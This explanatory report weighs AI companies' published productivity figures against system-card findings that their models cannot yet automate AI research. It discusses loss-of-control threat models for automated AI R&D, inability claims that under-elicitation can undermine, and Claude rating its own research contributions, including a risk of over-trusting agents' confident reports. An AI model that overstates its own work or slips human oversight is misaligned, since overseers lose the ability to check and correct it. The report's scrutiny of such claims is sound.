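# AI developers' claims about their agents' productivity and their system cards' findings of limited autonomy

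## What are the two accounts, and where do they conflict?

Companies that develop large AI models make two kinds of public statement about how much of their own work those models can do. The first kind concerns productivity, including how much of the company's code its AI agents write, how much faster its staff work with them, and how long a research task an agent can complete. (An agent is a model with software that lets it act, for instance by editing files and running programs, as well as answer questions.) The second kind reports the results of safety tests, usually that the same models cannot do AI research and development (AI R&D) on their own and do not speed it up enough to count as dangerous. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models.

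Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave both accounts in the spring of 2026. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, on how far AI development could be automated, reported that as of May Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, counting only lines that went into production. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single-digit percentages. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

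The other statement, from April, concerns a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, quotes Anthropic as writing in the model's system card that the acceleration from AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace of progress. "AI-attributable" means due to AI rather than to extra staff or computing power. The AI R&D part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as corrected on 8 April, does not contain that phrase but reports much the same finding. Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled its overall progress, and concluded that the model was below the level of ability at which its safety policy treats automated research as a danger.

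These two statements can both be true. A company could have a model write nearly all its code and still improve its models no faster than before, if writing code was never what limited its progress. But someone who knows only the code figure will probably conclude that AI is well on its way to building AI, while someone who knows only the April finding will conclude that it isn't. Other passages conflict more directly. In the essay, Anthropic wrote that Claude can already match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that many of its staff now rate Claude's code about as good as human code. In a system card from the same month, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that on AI R&D the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". In July Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers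 and engineers, and in September it again placed a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, well below them.

### System cards, safety frameworks and thresholds

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and covers hacking skills, weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour, among other topics.

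Much of that testing follows from the developer's safety framework, a policy in which the developer names dangerous capabilities and states what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary and rewrote in February 2026. A capability threshold is the level of ability or effect at which a framework calls for stronger measures. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first general-purpose model with the mitigations for that level.

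Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D is, roughly, a model that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Specialists inside the company write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic may still release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges that the safeguards already in place keep the risk low.

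### Why developers treat AI R&D as a danger

Safety frameworks also cover what an outsider might do with a model, such as build a weapon or break into a network. For AI R&D, the concern is how the developer uses it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can already help with parts of this. The worry is that when it helps a lot, a better model will do better research, which will produce a still better model, and the cycle will repeat.

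Anthropic identifies this feedback loop as the threat behind its AI R&D threshold, and wants the threshold to trigger early in the loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. In the most extreme version of the argument, the loop leads to an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid, accelerating progress that ends in AI far beyond human ability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether this could happen with a fixed amount of computer hardware. Sceptics doubt that progress would become extremely fast, because they expect the design and manufacture of hardware to hold it back.

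Chan and colleagues argue that even a milder acceleration could do harm. Dangerous capabilities, including ones relevant to weapons of mass destruction, would arrive sooner, while governments would still need years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Researchers who stop doing the work by hand could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, just as the amount of work to check increases. And a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people in a position to object to what it builds. Anthropic adds in *When AI builds itself* that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. But Chan and colleagues also say that AI could speed up safety research and take over some of the checking.

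Keeping a model off the market does not remove this risk. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's hacking skills, but the company's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

In its April system card, Anthropic made an inability claim about AI R&D. An inability claim says that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Developers can also argue for safety in other ways. Anthropic conceded in the same card that Mythos Preview might well be capable enough to matter in helping with known chemical and biological weapons, so for that risk it relied on classifiers, programs that monitor a model's conversations for dangerous content.

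It is hard to show by testing that a model can't do something. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool. The results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the best a model can do. For its automated biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It also tested a version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability, and it reported the highest score that any version reached.

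Elicitation includes the choice of scaffold (or "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and so makes it an agent. One result in the April card shows how much the scaffold can matter. In the test, a model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on an AI chip. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work, and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to forty. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from just short of a day's work to more than a full working week. Mythos Preview, a much more capable model overall, reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, so on this task a change of scaffold gained more than a new generation of model did.

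Other testing problems can also hide a model's ability. Anthropic found a bug in its test software that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take into account at once, even those that could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and said that its earlier determinations stood. Outside testers who tried Mythos Preview on AI research tasks ran so short of time that the card presents their results as a lower bound.

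Anthropic also asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents. It also argued that better elicitation would not generally fix the faults it had seen, such as confident false answers to direct questions, because several employees had worked full-time on those faults for months. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the company's own experience, which outsiders have little way to check.

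### Who makes each kind of statement

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model release, and its framework requires it to explain publicly how a significantly more capable model changes its latest risk assessment. The company also uses the findings to decide on releases and safeguards. Outsiders see some of the evidence. METR and the research group Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before release. Anthropic also gave METR an unpublished supplement for *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's check on the company's February 2026 risk report.

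The productivity claims come from many more places, and some, but not all, are marketing or close to it. AI companies sell coding agents, so a chief executive who praises what they do for engineers is also recommending a product. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on some of the strongest engineers he has met, who are "now handing over almost all their coding to AI". They also cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, and report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Claims like these appear in launch posts and interviews, where readers don't expect a list of caveats.

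*When AI builds itself* fits the label badly. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, and they want policymakers, researchers and rival companies to prepare for AI that improves itself. They argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause development, and they call the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. A cynic could say that warning people how powerful a product has become also promotes it. That is harder to argue about a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international agreement, according to the think tank IFP. One of the letter's premises was that their employers were close to fully automating AI R&D.

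By October the claims had also reached investors. Anthropic filed a share prospectus, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company used much of it to warn potential investors of risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

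### Three readings

One explanation for the gap is that companies inflate their productivity claims, or at least believe flattering numbers too easily. In a survey for the April card, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of this figure, questions what Anthropic means by it, and argues that if it were real, advanced AI should be expected far sooner. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. Anthropic also investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different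 kind.

The system cards may also understate what the models can do, because poor elicitation in testing can only make a model look less able than it is. Mythos Preview had beaten the top human marks on the research tasks that Anthropic once used to rule the danger out, so the company relied largely on its own judgement of how the model performed in daily work. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Kwa notes that he cannot criticise the company's method for estimating its progress, because the company has not published it.

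Or the two accounts may measure different things and both be true. Kwa leans toward this reading. He estimates that Anthropic's coding agents alone make each researcher somewhat more than twice as productive, and he thinks this is consistent with the pace of progress less than doubling, because progress also depends on computing power. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in the April card. The other two readings could also hold, since a figure can measure something different and also be too high. This reading doesn't settle how much productivity must rise to double the pace of progress, and estimates differ widely. Kwa guesses that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive, which is less than Anthropic's staff had already reported for themselves. Anthropic estimates that doubling would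 take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

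## What do the published productivity figures measure?

A code share is the percentage of a company's new code that the company attributes to AI. It can vary greatly depending on what the company counts as code and how it decides which lines came from AI. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure without explaining either, and an outsider who tried to check it got a figure little more than half as large.

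### Amodei's 90% and Greenblatt's check

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Seven months later, at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, he told its chief executive, Marc Benioff, that some people thought the prediction had failed. But he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model really wrote 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, though not uniformly.

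Many readers never saw the qualification. *90% коду в компанії пише штучний інтелект, але він не замінить розробників*, a report on the Ukrainian technology site Highload, changed "many" teams to most teams, and other outlets did not mention teams.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) that the 90% claim was false as most people would understand it. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Merged code is code that a company accepts into a codebase that other employees might use or that it might deploy. Greenblatt didn't have the company's records, so he relied on interviews with Amodei, who in one of them gave the share as "70, 80, 90%", and on what Anthropic employees had said in private or at a conference. His 50% is therefore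 an informed estimate, and the true figure could have been some way off.

Greenblatt thought AI's share might be closer to 90% on a much wider count that includes code programmers run once and throw away. They write a lot of this code, for instance to draw a chart or rename a batch of files, and none of it enters the shared codebase. AI makes these scripts so easy to produce that people ask for many more of them. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, half written by AI and half by people, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. The scripts may have been useful, but the team merged the same 1,000 lines under either count.

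Commenters on the post described other ways a company could reach the same percentage. One pointed out that a team will produce more of the kind of code a tool is good at, such as automated tests, so the total grows and the tool's share rises while it replaces very little human work. Another imagined a company with nine simple web apps, all written by AI, and a tenth codebase, containing its most valuable algorithms, that people still write mostly by hand.

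Amodei and Greenblatt disagreed even more about how much productivity would rise if a model wrote 90% of the code. According to Highload, Amodei said that a company in this position would need as many engineers as before, or more, and that they would become ten times as productive. That would follow if every line took the same effort, because engineers would have only a tenth of the work left. Greenblatt guessed that the gain was less than twofold. The remaining lines may be harder to write, and somebody still has to decide what to build and check what the model wrote.

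### The code share that Anthropic defined

Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more official and to explain exactly what it included. The company did much of this in 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. In a footnote, Anthropic defines its figure of more than 80% for May as the share of lines of code merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The 90% or more that its leaders had been quoting was an estimate that also included scripts and experimental code.

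Anthropic calls its published measure the more conservative one because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and because the unattributed lines include automatically generated code and other material that people didn't write by hand. People therefore typed less than the remaining 20% or so, perhaps much less, and the published figure probably understates how much of the code Claude wrote relative to people.

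The code share is weaker evidence about who did the thinking. One programmer who commented on Greenblatt's post had Claude write more than 90% of their code, but described it as a more heavily automated keyboard that they supervised closely. They estimated that Claude did something interesting on its own, and got it into production without heavy rewriting, perhaps 10% of the time. Code would count toward the 80% in the same way whether an engineer dictated every step or handed over a whole problem. Anthropic's engineers have been moving toward handing over whole problems, but that change wouldn't be visible in the code share.

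Anthropic's share prospectus, first filed in October and later amended, gives a higher figure, attributing to Claude more than 90% of "contributions" to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't explain how much of the code reaches production without human alterations. Anthropic warns investors in it that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

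Claude's share may have risen from 80% to 90% over the summer, but the two figures don't establish that it did. The May figure counts merged lines, while the September figure counts something else, or at least something with another name. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had already given "90%-plus" on a podcast without saying what he was counting. The company has quoted some version of the 90% figure since October 2025, though the code it describes has changed a great deal.

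### Lines per engineer

Anthropic's other coding figure, an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, measures volume. (The essay's introduction words it slightly differently, giving the increase as an average against a baseline of 2021 to 2025.) Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work for longer without help. This timing is fairly good evidence that the models caused the increase.

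The company says the figure overstates the productivity gain because lines measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding, but models can pad code without that motive. A programmer who replied to Greenblatt's post gave code comments, over-cautious error handling and especially tests as examples, and reported seeing small changes in which this extra code was five times as long as the code that implemented the change. The programmer still thought the extra code had some value.

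Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the prospectus that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September was more than 45 times that of 2024. If this measure is comparable to the earlier one, code output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's staff also grew more than fivefold from the end of 2024. If the number of engineers kept pace, the company was adding code at over 200 times the 2024 rate, though no one at Anthropic has claimed that it gets 200 times as much done.

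The figures for code volume and Claude's share are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 was one unit, output in the spring of 2026 was eight units, of which just under 20%, or about one and a half units, was not credited to Claude. On the September figures, the part not credited to Claude could be as much as four and a half units. Engineers who mostly direct and review are surely not typing four times as much code as they did in 2024, when they wrote nearly everything themselves. One Anthropic employee quoted in the essay hadn't written any code in about five months. Either much of the unattributed code also comes from machines, or the prospectus uses different units for "contributions" and "volume".

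Some of the additional code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly valuable, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so it would be wrong to say that Claude saved the company four years of work.

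Code volume has also risen sharply outside Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about fourteen times the 2025 rate. This increase is unlikely to mean that the world's programmers became fourteen times as productive.

### Google and other companies

Google began publishing the AI-generated share of its code earlier than most companies. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, the company put the share at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and most recently 75%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the first figure on an earnings call as the share of new code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted. This measure counts AI-generated code the same way whether the AI completed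 half a line or wrote an entire program.

Google's share of AI-written code also depends on how it is counted. A few months before the 25% figure, Google's researchers published one of 50%. They divided the number of characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those and the characters that engineers typed, leaving out pasted text. Google could therefore have defended saying in 2024 that AI wrote either a quarter or half of its code.

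Comparisons between companies are even harder. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a figure of 20% to 30% for the code in the company's repositories and some of its projects. Repositories contain old code as well as new, so if Nadella meant all of it, the figure would be far below Google's even if both companies used AI equally. The payments company Chime reported a rise from 29% to 84% in four months, but it was counting shipped code that its developers had written with AI assistance, and that assistance could have been very slight. Thubron describes the companies as competing for bragging rights and warns that their numbers are not always comparable.

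Google's series shows the direction of change fairly well. If the company kept its method the same, AI's share of new code rose from a minority to a large majority in under two years. The series doesn't show whether Google's products improved any faster.

### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents than about its code share. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post by OpenAI, reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. By October the figure had reached 5.7, up from 0.5 earlier, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

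This is a ratio of running time to working time. A researcher who starts six agents in the morning and leaves them running for eight hours adds six agent-workdays to the count, whether the agents solve six problems or get stuck on all of them. Watching a training run (the long computation that produces a model) is among the tasks that OpenAI's agents do best, and an agent that watched one all day would presumably add a full workday too. The count also doesn't adjust for speed. An agent can sometimes do a person's day of work in minutes, and at other times spend hours on something a person would immediately see was hopeless. A ratio of 5.7 therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of 5.7 extra researchers for each one on its staff.

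OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, counting everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects. Its records cover most agent use, but not all of it, because the tools change so quickly.

Use is also more uneven than an average shows. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, puts the median researcher's daily use in October at $2,400, at the list prices that customers pay, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. The heaviest users probably account for a large part of the agent time. In mid-August the amounts were just over $600 and $7,000, so the dollar value of agent use grew three- or fourfold while agent time per workday didn't quite double. The agents must have used more text per hour or more expensive models. Neither series measures how much more the agents achieved.

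Anthropic's prospectus contains a similar dollar measure. At customer prices, the value of the company's own Claude use passed its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic sets these prices and supplies the product to itself. The figures measure how heavily it uses Claude. An outside customer would certainly need good reasons to spend that much, but a company with spare computing power might not need them to use its own product as heavily.

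OpenAI writes that measures like the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't be the only cause. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise says that the November figures do not on their own establish that science is moving faster.

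Publications that repeat these figures tend to omit the caveats. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that "output for the typical research employee" had risen 124-fold since December. The sentence is about growth in usage, so "output" almost certainly means tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces, rather than research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had earlier reported a 56-fold rise for research staff between November 2025 and June 2026, and clearly labelled it as tokens. OpenAI then reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay on what AI can do for businesses. The essay replaced the methods appendix with a one-line source note, which misprints the "standard" eight-hour workday as a "Stanford" one.

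Two more modest findings in the September post may be more informative. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by type of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating results, and found that use had grown in every category but that very little of it was high-level planning. It also found that researchers were posting fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help from other teams, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions. If researchers haven't taken their questions to another channel, agents are probably answering them. The decline is evidence of a real saving in working time, though a small one compared with a figure like 5.7.

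### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to capture research as well as code. It sorts the company's AI R&D by how much of it Claude does, on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, no AI takes part. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement.

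Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, including the 26% that Claude led, so Claude was collaborating under close direction on roughly two-thirds of the work. None of the work had reached AL5.

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) made the result sound a little stronger by replacing Anthropic's "leads" with "drives", and called the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) sensibly kept the company's verb in quotation marks. In ordinary English, the person who leads a research project picks the question, but on this scale Claude can "lead" the work even when a person chose the question and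 wrote the prompt.

To build the index, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and used Claude for the rating. This makes some sense, because no team of people could read the daily records of a company with thousands of staff, but it also means that Claude rated its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists.

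The bias could go either way. Claude might trust an agent's confident report of its work too much. Written records might also favour the agents, since an agent leaves a trace of every step, while a researcher may change direction after a conversation that nobody writes down. But instructions in Slack might make supervision look closer than it was.

Anthropic tested for rater bias in an earlier experiment. It showed Claude models points in real research sessions where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. The best model won 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test at points where the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge wasn't simply favoring AI. But comparing two suggestions when the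 outcome is available is easier than working out from Slack who had led a project.

A constant bias in the ratings would affect the trend less than the level. If the same rater applied the same standard in February and August, the rise from less than 1% to 26% is probably real, because a modest bias could hardly produce a change that large. The size of the rise is harder to interpret. A lot of work sat just below the "leads" level, and a moderate improvement in the models might have moved much of it up to that level at once. Neither Mint nor Business Today reports how Anthropic weighed one piece of work against another, so 26% of "work" could be a share of tasks, of hours or of something weighted by importance. A routine data-processing job would count for very different amounts under each measure.

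Even so, the index is the public figure most relevant to whether AI is taking over AI research, because it measures who directed the work. It is also reasonably consistent with a system card that ranks the same models below human engineers, since a model that needs only a prompt and a supervisor for a quarter of the work may still be a poor replacement for the supervisor.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. That is between five and six agents for each of the 5,300 employees it had at the end of September. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 is similar only by coincidence. The Anthropic ratio, calculated for this report, divides the number of agents running at a given moment by the company's whole staff, while OpenAI divided its agents' total running hours by the working days of its research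 staff.

### Staff estimates and METR's trial

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams, asking them directly about their productivity. The survey asked how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

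The wording is more careful than most. The last condition is meant to exclude extra work that people take on only because AI makes it easy, like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents might not have thought hard about the details of the question. Respondents also had to imagine working without any AI, which some had not done for a long time.

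Anthropic pointed to METR's research as a further reason for doubt. The 2025 experiment that Kwa recalls was a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, mostly bug fixes, new features and tidying of existing code. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. Because the assignment was random, any difference in completion time should be due to AI rather than to easier tasks.

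Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. With only 16 programmers, the estimate was imprecise, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the programmers believed.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers completed tasks about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger, because the trial was losing participants and tasks. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks they didn't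 want to do without it. Those would have tended to be the tasks on which AI helped most.

The gap between impression and measurement in the first trial is still relevant. The programmers felt that they needed 80% of the normal time when they needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. If Anthropic's staff made a proportionate error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Their error might be smaller or larger, since they are different people using a much stronger model. But a misjudgement as bad as the one METR found would probably reduce Anthropic's figure without coming close to eliminating the gain.

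METR raised the same difficulty in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing its own work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Taking the median of 130 guesses reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but if nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as the programmers in the trial did, the median will be wrong too.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, which may be a harder question to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. According to iXBT, 101 researchers responded. If 60% of a team can do as much with the agents as the full team can without them, the agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. That is well below Anthropic's figure of four, but the two are not strictly comparable.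 Anthropic asked about having no AI tools, whereas someone who lost OpenAI's frontier agents might still have had older ones. People may also be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, even in a survey.

### From code to finished software

Researchers outside the AI companies can compare how much code people produce with how much software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang did this in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

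Activity rose by 180%, to nearly three times its earlier level, while releases rose by 30%. Most of the extra activity had not turned into extra releases, and the extra software had not found extra users. Delay could explain part of this, since a project may take months to turn new code into a release. Some of the additional code may also have improved existing releases, which a count of releases would miss. Downloads also depend on demand, which doesn't necessarily grow with the supply of software.

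The study can't give the right discount for Anthropic or OpenAI, because AI companies differ from the average software project. They have unusually skilled staff and nearly unlimited access to the best models, and much of their code goes into experiments that they never release. But the same kind of loss is visible at Anthropic. The company found that human code review had become a bottleneck as the volume of code increased, and that its staff were producing far more ideas and tools than it could pursue. How much the extra code improves the models is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on computing power.

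### What each figure supports

| Figure | What the company counted | What it supports | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 80% of code, May 2026 | Merged lines that its own records attribute to Claude | Claude types most of the production code | Claude does 80% of the work, or decides what to build |
| Anthropic's prospectus: over 90%, and 45 times the volume per engineer (Business Standard) | "Contributions", which it doesn't define, and code volume | People write very little by hand, and volume is rising fast | A rise from 80% to 90% on one measure, or a 45-fold productivity gain |
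| Google: 25%, 50%, then 75% (Thubron) | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | AI's role in coding has grown quickly | A ranking of Google against other companies, or faster product development |
| OpenAI: 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday (iXBT) | Hours that agents run, in units of eight | Researchers run many agents at once and rely on them daily | 5.7 researchers' worth of extra output |
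| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI R&D (Mint) | Work records, rated by Claude | Claude needs less direction than it did in February | Research without people, or an exact share of the work |
| Anthropic: fourfold output, March 2026 | Estimates by 130 research staff | Staff find the model very useful, and a gain well above zero is likely | A measured fourfold gain, or a fourfold rise in the pace of progress |

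## What does it show when an agent works for hours on its own?

When a company announces that a model worked on its own for a whole day, it usually means the model's running time, as with OpenAI's agent-workdays. To judge such an announcement, a reader needs to know how long the agent ran, how long a skilled person would have needed for the task, what share of attempts succeed, and how much help people gave along the way.

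Suppose an agent takes 24 hours to move a program onto a new database, a task that would take a skilled programmer three hours. The company could truthfully announce that its agent had worked for 24 hours, but the task was only three hours of human work. Now suppose the agent attempts ten tasks that would each take the programmer three hours, and it completes five. Its 50% time horizon is then about three hours. If an engineer had to step in during two of the five successes, perhaps to supply a missing password, the agent completed only three of the ten tasks without help, and its unaided 50% time horizon is shorter than three hours.

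The agent may still be worth using. If the engineer spends an hour writing the instructions and checking the result, and does the three-hour task by hand whenever the agent fails, she spends one hour on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. That averages two and a half hours, so she saves half an hour per task, although the agent ran for 24 hours.

A shorter run can achieve far more. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer pointed Claude at the problem with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. The run was a twelfth as long as the invented one and accomplished at least five times as much. However, Anthropic selected this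 single success, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

### Two launch claims from 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had seen the model stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. OpenAI launched the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and said the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. METR estimated the 50% time horizon at just under two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

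These figures don't contradict each other, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had estimates of the human time for each, most of them from contractors who had done the work. It then fitted a curve relating the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. If *p* is that chance, *t* the human time and *H* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

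ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*H* / *t*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For this model, METR found an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Together the two horizons imply that each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by a little over 40%. Extending the curve to a task that takes a person 24 working hours gives a success rate of about one in seven. That is a rough figure, since METR's range for the 50% horizon alone ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

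METR also tried the model on two longer projects, a text-based adventure game and a program that tells users when and where to stargaze. Each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, including three with an earlier version, though one stargazing attempt got part of the way.

Letting the model run longer didn't help much either. METR allowed it 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its previous tests, and found only modest gains beyond five million. It also tried automatic compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work so an agent can continue after its context fills up. Agents that run for a day depend on techniques like this. In METR's preliminary comparison, compaction did not lengthen the time horizon, and with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold it fell below an hour. METR couldn't run the scaffolds on exactly the same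 tasks, and it suspected OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

### Where time horizons stand

Time horizons have grown quickly since then. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that the 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

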